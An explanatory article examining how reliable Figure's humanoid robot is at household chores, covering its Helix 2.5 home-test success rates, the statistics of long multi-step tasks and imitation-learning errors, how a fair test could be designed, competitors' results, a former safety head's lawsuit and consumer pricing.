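The time limits were generous. The robot had 12 minutes for four towels, but one run in Figure's footage took a little over five, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In a different clip, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. The test allowed such second attempts, so a run failed only if the robot didn't recover in time or a person had to stop it.

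### How exact is the 56%?

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 61%. But they weren't fully independent, because the robot did about 14 trials in each home. A bed jammed against a wall can spoil every attempt at making it, so 14 trials in one home provide less information than one trial in each of 14 homes. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the width of the interval by

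$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

m is the number of trials per home, and ρ measures how similar the results within a home are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different homes) to 1 (always the same). The published totals aren't enough to calculate ρ. If ρ were a modest 0.1, the interval would widen to between 49% and 64%.

爱范儿 reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, who leads Figure's AI work, also stressed that the robot had succeeded in every home. That is weak evidence of reliability, because even in a home so awkward that the robot succeeded only one time in five, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts.

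These calculations cover only homes like the ones Figure rented. The writer for 极客公园 watched the videos and thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. 爱范儿 says rented homes lack things like Lego bricks on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. A family's own clutter might well lower the success rate.

Figure also ran and scored the test itself. The evaluation was blind, according to 智东西, which should mean that the people judging a trial didn't know which policy was running. Adcock posted four hours of footage, much more than the four minutes Figure released in January. But that can't be everything, because the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill more than seven hours if each took about five minutes.

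### How does this compare with Helix 02?

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same chore on data from the site where Figure tested it. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as the Helix 02 policy did at its single familiar site, with half as much data on the chore. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure summed this up as half the cost and 30 times the reach.

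The "half the data" claim excludes Index. Counting Index, Helix 2.5 used far more data, but Figure can reuse Index for every later chore, whereas a recording of towels is mostly useful for tasks with towels.

The comparison is also the closest thing to a published success rate for Helix 02. Neither 爱范儿 nor 华尔街见闻 gives the rate or names the chore, but the results for Helix 2.5 allow a rough estimate. If the chore was one of the three in the table and Figure scored both models the same way, Helix 02 succeeded in roughly 40% to 67% of attempts in a place it had been trained in.

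Dishwashing wasn't among the three chores, so these numbers can't be applied directly to the January run. Figure may have trained Helix 02 on much more data for dishwashing, or the robot may have been less reliable at it because the task has more steps and needs finer placement. Still, the comparison makes it hard to assume that Helix 02 was close to perfect, even in a familiar kitchen.

The robot would probably have done worse in a new kitchen. The policies without Index offer a rough comparison because they were tested in places where they had not been trained, and they completed 8% of trials. But they lacked Helix 02's pretrained vision-language model, which may have helped it cope with unfamiliar objects.

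### Does 56% count as generalization?

极客公园 reports that two of Figure's competitors publicly criticised the result. One of them, Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, who had earlier questioned the plastic dishes, focused on the 183 failures rather than the 237 successes. He wrote that useful work is generalization plus reliability.

This is hard to dispute as a standard for a product. If a robot tidies away all the toys four times in ten, its owner has to check the room every time. Salvador likewise concluded that the results are far from dependable household work. But Zhao's argument concerns the second half of the sum and leaves open whether Figure has made progress on the first. The total of 183 also gives equal weight to very different failures, such as a trial in which one toy stayed under the sofa and one that a person had to stop for safety.

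Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the numbers prove imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time, so a robot that fails 44% of the time does not generalize at all.

This definition mixes reliability with generalization. A policy that succeeds 56% of the time in every kitchen, including its own, is unreliable, but it does no worse in unfamiliar kitchens. Measuring generalization requires comparing success in familiar and unfamiliar places. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 comes close to this and showed no loss, though it involved two different models. A cleaner test would train Helix 2.5 on data from one of the 30 homes and measure how much its success rate there rose. A rise to 95%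 would mean that unfamiliarity explained most of the failures, while a rate still near 56% would mean that the chores themselves were the problem.

Ensslen's claim about imitation also fits poorly with Figure's main result. Both sets of policies learned from examples of what people do, and success on beds the robot had never encountered rose from 8% to 56% when Figure added more varied examples. If learning by imitation could not generalize, the added examples shouldn't have helped.

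The weaker claim that imitation alone won't make robots reliable is more plausible. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with very large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. The second stage would give a policy practice with failures, which human demonstrations rarely provide.

### How strong is Figure's case for more data?

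Figure bases its case on the jump from 8% to 56%, which is far too large to be chance. Because the two sets of policies differed only in their pretraining, Index is the most likely cause. Each task in the test made up at most 1.90% of Index, according to 华尔街见闻. That could still be a lot of footage, since 1.90% of a single day's uploads at the current rate of collection would be about 960 hours.

The comparison also used a weak baseline. Pretraining on Index did much better than no pretraining, but a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, the usual starting point, might have scored well above 8%.

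A robot can finish six times as many chores without becoming six times better at handling things. If, for simplicity, we assume that a trial has 14 toys and that the robot has the same independent chance of putting away each one, a 5% success rate for the whole chore corresponds to about 81% per toy, and a 40% rate to about 94%. The robot then leaves behind about a third as many toys, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the gain in finished chores.

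Figure's expectation that more data will help is based on a separate experiment. It trained four models of the same size, doubling the amount of Index data each time and keeping the later training the same. With each doubling, the models' error in predicting a robot's next movement fell smoothly. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest one to within 0.54% of the total range. It calls this the first scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoid robots, meaning a regular relation between the amount of human data and the robot's performance.

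The reported fall was in prediction error, not in the number of failed chores. Average error depends mostly on ordinary moments, such as an arm moving through empty air, but a chore can fail in the half-second when a finger misses the corner of a towel. Figure has reported success rates in the homes for only two amounts of Index data, none and all of it, which is too few to predict whether the next doubling would bring 60% or 80%. The experiment is still a good reason to collect more data. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure says that the general-purpose humanoid is not a solved problem and calls Helix 2.5 first evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from people to new places.

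### Physical Intelligence's robots in new homes

Other robots had already worked in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which appeared 17 months before Figure's test, described generalization as a bigger challenge in robotics than agility or dexterity.

Physical Intelligence addressed the one-kitchen problem more directly than Figure did. It recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots working in many real homes, then added data from other kinds of robots, spoken instructions from human supervisors, and web material such as captioned pictures. Because robots collected data in a variety of kitchens, the model depended less on translating human hand movements into robot hand movements.

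The company's newer model comes closer to the dishwasher problem because it can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including for multi-stage jobs that involve kitchen appliances. It can also transfer skills between robots. In one test, it folded laundry with a robot that had no training on that task.

These results can't be ranked against Figure's 56% because the chores and scoring differ. The robots differ too. π0.5 ran on arms mounted on wheeled bases, which can't fall over while reaching but need enough clear floor to turn. Figure's robot had to walk around beds in narrow rooms and keep its balance while pulling a duvet. So Figure claims only that this is the first time a humanoid has used its whole body in so many new homes.

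Index is based on the assumption that human data can replace robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech also tested this idea in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained models on increasingly varied robot data, then fine-tuned them with and without recordings of people. They tested the robots in four kinds of situation that appeared only in the human recordings. The recordings helped only when the earlier robot data was varied enough.

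Helix 2.5 gained a great deal from recordings of people despite having no robot data in its pretraining, which seems to differ from Kareer and colleagues' result. But they added their human recordings at the end, to a model that had already learned to control robots, while Figure used a much larger collection from the start. The results could both be true if a model needs a wide range of experience, from robots or from people, before it can apply a person's movements to a robot's body. Figure could test this for dishes by giving Helix 2.5 recordings from a few kitchens and sending the robot to unload a dishwasher in 30 others.

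## How often would it finish the job without a mistake?

Nobody outside Figure knows. When the company announced the demonstration in January 2026, it called the results "early" and gave no success rate, number of attempts or list of failures for the dishwasher task. It doesn't seem to have published any of these since. In September 2026 it released success rates for Helix 2.5, but only for tasks involving beds, towels and toys.

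The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. A robot that misses a cup, reaches again and puts it on the shelf has made a mistake but still finished the job, and most owners would accept that. A sensible definition of success is that the clean dishes end up in the cabinets and the dirty ones in the machine, the wash starts, nothing breaks and nobody helps.

### Sixty-one chances to fail

Suppose that each of the 61 actions succeeds with probability p, that a single failure ruins the run, and that the result of one action has no effect on the others. The chance of finishing the whole run is then

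$$P = p^{61}$$

| Success rate per action | Chance of finishing the run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 4% |
| 99% | 54% |
| 99.83% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

A robot that fails at one action in 20 would finish the kitchen run only about once in 23 attempts, though it may look competent to someone who watches it for a few seconds. If it succeeded at 99% of actions, it would still fail almost half its runs. To finish nine runs out of ten, it could fail only once in about 580 actions.

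These rates depend on how Figure counts actions. If the same run were counted as 15 complete errands, a 90% chance of finishing would require a 99.3% success rate per errand. If it were counted as 198 single movements, it would require 99.95% per movement. The robot is equally reliable in both cases, so a success rate "per action" means little without a definition of an action.

The formula is also too harsh, because a robot can often repair a slip. If s is the share of actions that succeed at first and r is the share of slips that the robot repairs, the chance becomes

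$$P = \bigl(s + (1-s)\,r\bigr)^{61}$$

If 95% of actions succeed on the first try and the robot repairs 90% of its slips, each action eventually succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the robot finishes about 74% of its runs. It would finish 21% if it repaired only half of its slips, and 4% if it repaired none.

Recovering from mistakes can matter more than precision in a long chore. Figure hasn't said how many mistakes the robot corrected in the January demonstration or how often its corrections fail. The robot can pick up a cup that has tipped over in the rack, but some mistakes, such as breaking a cup, can't be corrected.

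### Why the actions aren't independent

Some actions are harder than others. Suppose 56 of the 61 succeed 99.9% of the time and the other five, such as lifting the dishwasher door with a foot, succeed 90% of the time. The robot would then finish 56% of its runs without a mistake. Making the 56 easy actions perfect would raise that rate only to 59%, while raising the five hard ones to 99% would bring it to 90%. Engineers would need to know which actions fail, which they can't learn from an overall success rate.

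Actions in the same run also share conditions. Suppose the success rate per action is 99.9% on cloudy days and 98.1% on sunny ones, when glare makes the dishes harder to find. If half the days are sunny, the average is 99%, and the simple formula gives a 54% chance of finishing. The true chance is 63%, because the failures are concentrated on sunny days and so more runs have none.

One mistake can also cause others. If the robot leaves a plate sticking out, it may then fail to push in the rack, close the door and start the wash. Those four failures ruin only one run, so the formula again underestimates the chance of a run without mistakes if p is the average over complete runs.

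It is too optimistic, however, if engineers measured p by testing each action separately from a tidy start. In a complete run, the robot begins each action with whatever mess the earlier ones left.

### How small errors grow

Policies trained by imitation are especially prone to compounding errors. Suppose the robot sets a bowl down half a centimetre too far to the left. The next bowl touches it and tilts. The camera now shows two bowls leaning against each other, which may never have happened in the demonstrations because the people placed their bowls properly. The policy has little to guide it, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the scene drifts further from the training data.

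Researchers call these compounding errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage they can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here π is the learned policy and π* is the policy of the expert, the person who gave the demonstrations. J is the expected total penalty for a run, in which each step is given a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters.

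T appears squared because the policy can go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the number of spoiled steps. With 61 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, the limit is 3.7 spoiled steps per run, compared with 0.06 if each mistake affected only its own step.

The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual extra cost may be lower, although Ross and colleagues note that it does grow with the square of T in some problems. The formula is also hard to apply to Helix 02. If each of the 48,000 sets of joint targets in a four-minute run counts as a step, the formula provides almost no information, because its limit is higher than the worst possible cost unless the policy differs from the expert less than once in 48,000 steps.

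The outlook is better if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the extra cost to u. Ross and colleagues show that the limit then becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With u = 3, the 61-step example has at most 0.18 spoiled steps per run instead of 3.7. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learned policy itself gets into, including messy ones, and ordinary demonstrations don't cover those well.

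Their method for collecting the missing data is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In a kitchen, engineers would let the robot load the rack, record the situations it got into and ask a person what to do in each one. They would add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. After a few rounds, the data would include leaning bowls and the movements that straighten them. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

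### What newer research adds

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can avoid the growth with T² without DAgger's extra rounds. The network is trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If a single network controls the whole run and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the limit on how far the network's total score falls below the expert's grows only in proportion to T. If the total score stays within a fixed range, for example because a run simply succeeds or fails, the limit needn't grow with T at all.

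In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse. But the theory assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. It also gives weaker guarantees when the expert's choices vary, as people's usually do when they load a dishwasher.

A policy that plays an Atari game can choose exactly the same button as the expert, but a joint angle can take any value in a range, so a robot's policy is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some such problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system would settle on its own after a disturbance, if the policy is smooth and always gives the same output for the same input.

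In one simulation built to be difficult, a policy that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than any of the learned policies. But this is a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous movements, and its performance didn't get worse as the task got longer.

The chance of finishing without a mistake depends mostly on whether errors shrink or grow between steps. If an error of one millimetre grows by 10% at each step, it exceeds a centimetre, roughly the margin a dish rack allows, after 25 steps. If each step instead halves the existing error and adds a new one of a millimetre, the total stays below two millimetres however long the chore is.

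Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two common practices can prevent exponential growth:

- **Action chunking.** Carrying out several movements between observations gives the policy fewer chances to react to its own errors in a way that makes them larger. It works if the system tends to settle by itself.
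- **Noise in the demonstrations.** While the expert works, a computer adds small random disturbances to the movements. The recordings then include the expert's corrections. This also helps in systems that don't settle by themselves, and unlike DAgger, it doesn't require the expert to come back after each round of training.

Zhang and colleagues note that a fast controller following position commands helps a robot settle. Helix 02 has one in System 0, so position errors in an empty arm may fade quickly. But System 0 can't make a sliding stack of bowls settle. The robot would need demonstrations that include corrections to do that. Figure used action chunks for package sorting, but it hasn't said whether it disturbed its demonstrators or collected corrections for the dishwasher task.

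None of these results gives a success rate for the kitchen run. But they show why engineers can't safely calculate one from tests of single actions, or assume that a robot able to work for four minutes can also work for forty.

### What can a single good run show?

The video shows one successful run, and its value as evidence depends on how Figure chose it. If a robot succeeds with probability q and a company films n attempts, the chance of at least one good run is

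$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Robot's true success rate | Good run in 1 attempt | In 5 attempts | In 20 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A robot that fails nine times out of ten would very probably produce a perfect video within 20 attempts. At four minutes each, those attempts would take no more than 80 minutes, plus the time to put the dishes back. It isn't known whether Figure filmed this way, and its claim of "no resets" covers only the run shown.

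If Figure had committed in advance to showing a single attempt, a robot with a 90% success rate would be nine times as likely to produce a successful video as one with a 10% rate. If Figure could pick the best of 20 attempts, the better robot would almost certainly produce a successful video and the worse one would have an 88% chance of doing so, so the video would hardly help a viewer tell them apart.

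Even a single run chosen in advance is weak evidence. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time still has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success therefore supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5%. Higher claims need a longer series of successes without a failure:

| Successes in a row | Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Running time at 4 minutes each |
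|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 5% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | Above 74% | 40 minutes |
| 29 | Above 90% | About 2 hours |
| 59 | Above 95% | About 4 hours |
| 299 | Above 99% | About 20 hours |

The test could allow one failure if it were longer. The robot would then need 45 successes in 46 attempts to support a success rate above 90%.

The same run is better evidence about the individual actions, because the robot had to complete all 61. If Figure chose the run in advance and the actions were independent, the run supports a success rate above 95% per action, counting repaired slips as successes. If it was the best of 20 runs, the supported rate falls to above 91%, and if it was the best of 100, to above 88%. A robot that failed at one action in five would be very unlikely to complete such a run, even in many attempts.

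The video is good evidence that the robot handles most steps well, but it doesn't show whether the robot usually finishes the job or rarely does. The rough estimate of Helix 02's success rate on another chore in a familiar place is 40% to 67%, which falls between these extremes. If the dishwasher task went equally well, each action would succeed about 98.5% to 99.3% of the time. That would be impressive for a single action, but an owner would still be disappointed, because the robot would fail to complete the whole job 33% to 60% of the time.

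### What do other companies report?

Some companies have published much higher success rates, but for shorter jobs. In the best-documented long run in Rivière and Denain's survey, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. 极客公园 reports that Sunday's newer model, ACT-2, succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes. Rivière and Denain also cite the Chinese battery maker CATL's claim that humanoid robots insert connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability.

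| Robot | Job | One trial | Success rate | Chance of 61 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA | Folding napkins | One napkin | 99.4% | 69% |
| Sunday | Folding clothes | One garment | 99.1% | 58% |
| CATL | Inserting connectors into battery packs | Presumably one connector | 99% | 54% |
| Figure, January 2026 | Unloading and loading a dishwasher | The whole run of 61 actions | Not published | Not applicable |

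The last column assumes independent trials and shows how much a success rate shrinks when the robot must succeed 61 times in a row. It doesn't rank the robots. Folding a garment takes several grasps and movements, so it is a bigger unit than one of Figure's actions, but the next garment doesn't depend on how well the robot folded the last one.

极客公园 similarly points out that Sunday's laundry result counted each garment separately, while Figure's September towel test counted four towels as one trial. Figure's 62% success rate for all four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. That closes much of the gap with Sunday's 99.1%, and the rest could come from differences in the robots, fabrics or rooms.

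The success rate also depends on the objects. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock. A dishwasher test would probably show similar differences between plastic bowls, wine glasses and forks, so a success rate for one load wouldn't apply to every load.

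The success rate a robot needs depends on how serious its failures are. DYNA's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry customers, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. At that rate, about 2,000 towels would be rejected, which is tolerable because somebody can refold a towel in seconds. A wine glass breaking inside a dishwasher is more serious than a badly folded towel, even if both count as one failure.

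### How could Figure test it properly?

Figure's September home tests covered other chores but used many of the methods that a good dishwasher test would need. They counted only complete chores and, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), were blind. 华尔街见闻 reports that each trial had its own starting arrangement and that Figure reset the scene the same way for every policy it compared.

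Before testing, Figure would have to set the number of runs and define success, preferably in public. Otherwise, it could stop after a lucky streak or decide afterwards that a plate leaning against its neighbour counted as a success. It would also have to use the same version of the software throughout, because a rate averaged over several versions wouldn't show how reliable any one of them is.

More runs would give a more precise estimate of the robot's success rate. If it succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to 83% to 94%. One hundred runs would take less than seven hours of robot time, plus the work of preparing the dishes. That is a modest effort for a company that put Helix 2.5 through 420 home trials.

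The starting arrangement should vary between runs. A computer could choose the number of bowls, cups and plates, their places in the racks, the robot's starting position, the lighting and whether a drawer is open. If people arrange the dishes by eye, they may gradually make the job easier without noticing. Rivière and Denain found that many robot demonstrations seem to rely on controlled setups, a narrow range of objects and frequent resets, so a success rate from one favourite arrangement would be weak evidence of how the robot would do with others.

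To compare two versions of the software, Figure should alternate between them so that a worn gripper or a sunny afternoon affects both, and should use the same set of starting arrangements for each. The people who reset the kitchen and judge the results shouldn't know which version is running. Otherwise, they might rescue the robot sooner when it's running the older version, or judge a badly placed cup more kindly when it's running the newer one.

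A comparison of two versions would also need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 80% to 90%. At four minutes each, the 400 runs would take nearly 27 hours, not counting resets between runs.

Careful robot studies use many attempts. Toyota Research Institute compared a general pretrained model, adapted to specific tasks, with models trained for only one task each. According to Rivière and Denain, the comparison used 1,800 attempts with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks, a conclusion that one video of each model could not have supported.

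Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but the results depend on how realistic the virtual kitchen is. A simulator may be wrong about how slippery a wet plate is or how much force it takes to move a sticking drawer. Engineers can use it to find weak points and compare versions, but they still need enough real runs to check that the simulated failures match the real ones.

Finally, Figure should report every run, including the ones it abandoned, and state where each failure began, whether a person had to step in and whether anything broke. Engineers couldn't tell from the success rate alone what to fix. Suppose the robot finished 74 of 100 runs. If 20 of the 26 failures began with the same drawer, engineers would have one obvious problem to fix, and an owner could leave that drawer open. If the failures were spread evenly over the chore, the robot would need to improve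 at almost everything.

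## How far is this from a robot that can do the dishes at home?

Doing the dishes at home usually means dealing with greasy pans, forks and a messy counter as well as bowls and cups. On 10 February 2026, two weeks after Figure released its video, Rivière and Denain compared robots with this larger job. They defined it as cleaning a kitchen after someone has cooked a meal, until the room is "not spotless, but visibly clean". The robot has to work on its own, use ordinary cloths, brushes and sprays, and do three things:

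- load the dirty dishes into a dishwasher and start it
- clean items and store them in cabinets and drawers
- remove visible debris from the cooking surfaces

They rated this job and the others in their survey on a five-step scale.

| Rating | What it means | A job with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the job | Cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen |
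| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in the real world, in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking and placing items in warehouses |

Rivière and Denain wrote that Figure had "the most complete dishwasher demonstration", but gave kitchen cleaning the second-lowest rating because no robot had done all three parts of it. Figure's robot had loaded and started a dishwasher and put clean dishes away. Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and stored items in drawers.

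The rating is low partly because the task is defined broadly. Rivière and Denain thought the dishwasher and countertop parts were each close to "Validated in lab". A household willing to scrub its own pans could therefore find a robot useful sooner than the overall rating suggests.

Some of their reservations apply to the dishwasher alone, however. Figure's robot handled no forks or knives and was roughly 40% slower than a person, and Figure hadn't shown it working in a new kitchen. The missing cutlery matters because the owner would still have to empty the cutlery basket after every wash.

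"40% slower" could mean that the robot works at 60% of a person's speed, so a person would need about 2.4 minutes for the four-minute run, or that it takes 40% longer, so a person would need about 2.9 minutes. Either speed would be fast for a kitchen robot. Rivière and Denain estimated that Sunday's and Skild AI's robots, which had also shown some dishwashing skills, were at least four times slower than a person.

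### What would an ordinary kitchen add?

The Decoder and Futurism noted that the January video doesn't show how the robot would cope in a different kitchen. Rivière and Denain suspect that familiar things in an unusual state, such as a plate with more food stuck to it or a nearly full dishwasher, may be more of a problem than a new room. They found no tests of such variations by Figure or Physical Intelligence.

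A pan is hard to hold because most of its weight is far from the hand. A 1.5-kilogram frying pan with its centre of mass 30 centimetres from the grip puts a torque of 4.4 newton-metres on the wrist, compared with about 0.1 newton-metres for a 150-gram plastic bowl held 7 centimetres from its centre. Many pans also aren't dishwasher-safe, so the robot would have to recognise these and wash them by hand.

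Some dried food survives the wash, so a robot that puts away everything in the rack will put dirty plates in with the clean ones. To avoid this, the robot has to inspect each plate as it unloads and set the dirty ones aside. Figure didn't list either among the steps of its run.

Loading a nearly full dishwasher is a packing problem, and it requires decisions that placing a dish in an empty slot does not. The robot may have to move a bowl before the last plate will fit. A large pot may take up the space of six cups, so the robot has to decide what to leave for the next load.

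Another dishwasher may have a separate cutlery tray at the top, or buttons on the upper edge of the door that are hidden when it is closed. A robot could load such a machine correctly and still fail to start it. Rivière and Denain count new appliance interfaces among the unsolved problems for household robots.

If a glass breaks, the robot should stop before it steps on the pieces or spreads them. It then has to find the transparent fragments on the floor and among the other dishes, or call someone who can. The January video couldn't show whether the robot can do this, because the dishes were plastic.

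A child or a pet can appear at any point in the chore. An open dishwasher door is at a toddler's height, and the robot may be leaning over it with its arms full of dishes. The dishes can block its view of the floor as a dog walks behind its foot. Figure mentions no such interruption in its account of the run. 极客公园 cites children, pets and fragile objects to explain why Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics cares so much about the failures in Figure's later home tests.

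### Does it matter that the robot is slow?

Speed matters much less in a home than in a factory, provided that nobody has to watch the robot. Rivière and Denain argue that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be valuable if it works while its owner is away. A dishwasher cycle commonly takes more than an hour, so a few extra minutes of loading make little difference.

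Suppose a household runs one load a day, and a person takes 10 minutes to unload and reload the machine, or 70 minutes a week. If the robot succeeds with each load with probability q, the owner has to step in 7(1 − q) times a week on average.

| Assumed success rate per load | Failed loads per week | Failed loads per year | Weeks without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | About 180 | 1% |
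| 80% | 1.4 | 73 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 37 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.07 | 4 | 93% |

At a 90% success rate, the owner steps in about once every ten days. If each failure takes 10 minutes to fix, the owner spends 7 minutes a week on the dishes and saves 63 minutes. The owner saves the same amount of time whether the robot takes 15 minutes per load or 50.

An owner who has to supervise the robot would spend more time than they save. At 60% of a person's speed, the robot needs almost 17 minutes for a load that takes a person 10. Standing by for all seven loads would take the owner nearly two hours a week, compared with 70 minutes to do the work themselves. A faster robot would help that owner, but one that could safely work alone would help far more.

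Even an owner who leaves the room may have to check the result. When a robot gets stuck and sends an alert, the owner only has to make the repair, but a robot that wrongly treats the job as finished can leave a dirty plate in the cupboard, and the owner learns to inspect every load. Checking each daily load for two minutes adds 14 minutes a week, twice the time spent on repairs in this example.

Broken dishes are a problem beyond the time they take to clean up. Suppose a household runs one load a day with 20 fragile items, and the robot handles each item twice, once to load it and once to unload it. That makes 14,600 handlings a year. If the robot breaks one item in every 4,000 handlings, the household loses three or four items a year and has to clean up the pieces each time. That would be very accurate work for a robot, but an owner might still not trust it with good wine glasses.

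Rivière and Denain think a general-purpose robot priced at around $20,000 could open a large consumer market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. This seems plausible for laundry, where a failure usually means refolding a shirt. For dishes, 90% would be acceptable only if most failures were equally harmless.

### Could it work safely near people?

A humanoid the size of Figure 03 can weigh about as much as an adult. L7, the robot in Liu and colleagues' carrying tests, weighs 65 kilograms. If a robot that heavy toppled and its centre of mass dropped 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 510 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack falling just over five metres.

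Walking on two legs also makes a robot harder to stop safely. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it collapse, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, whereas the base of an arm bolted to a bench usually stays where it is. The humanoid needs a way to lower itself under control, perhaps while holding a stack of plates.

Figure 03's soft covers and foam should make a slow bump less painful, but they can't remove the danger of a fall or a fast-moving arm. To address those dangers, the robot also has to detect people reliably and limit its speed and force around them.

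Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised concerns with executives about the safety of its robots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

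Gruendel says he warned Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, in September 2025 that the robots could fracture a human skull. He says that impact tests on a Figure 02 produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot left a gash three-quarters of an inch (about 2 centimetres) deep in a stainless-steel refrigerator door (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

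He also alleges that Figure gutted his safety plan after its funding round (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Kalil's blog post about the complaint, adds the allegations that the robots couldn't reliably sense when a person was near and that Figure hadn't completed safety certification for homes.

Figure told reporters that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods", according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. The company also said it would discredit the claims in court. By December 2026, none of them had been tested at trial, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

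The alleged impact tests involved Figure 02, which Figure has since retired. Figure wrote in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that maintaining those robots no longer made sense as the Figure 03 fleet grew, and that only a few remained in storage. Even if Gruendel's account is accurate, the tests wouldn't show how hard the newer robot can hit. But his allegations about certification and detecting people would matter for any model Figure wants to put in a home.

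### Can anyone buy one?

By December 2026, Figure had plenty of robots but hadn't started selling them to households. 极客公园 reported in September that the company claimed to have built more than 350 Figure 03s and to be finishing one an hour. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that it had built its 1,000th by early November. Adcock says the BotQ plant could make about 40,000 robots a year at full rate.

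In May 2026, Adcock described home sales as a near-term plan. *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (2026) quotes him saying that people would be able to lease a Figure 03 "for something like $600 a month". In November he was more cautious, saying he hoped a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, by about May 2027, but couldn't promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that consumer sales would follow only once Figure had proved the robot safe and reliable, and that leasing remained the likely arrangement.

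The $600 monthly lease price is an early estimate. At one load a day, it comes to about $20 per load if the robot does nothing else. The same money would pay for between three and four visits a month from a professional cleaner, at the US average of $175 per visit that Rivière and Denain give. A robot that only does dishes would be a poor bargain for most families, so the lease makes sense mainly if the robot can also do laundry and tidy up.

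Rivière and Denain listed Figure 03 at $130,000 in February. At $600 a month, a customer would take 18 years to pay that much. But the robot may cost Figure far less to make, since Koetsier reports that each Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor.

1X's Neo, a rival humanoid, is already closer to ordinary customers. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes a soft, slow-moving robot that customers can order for $20,000 or rent for $499 a month for at least six months. 1X says Neo can unload a dishwasher, but it still needs human help. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, a buyer's guide updated in October, says Neo is shipping to US homes and warns that people may operate it remotely.

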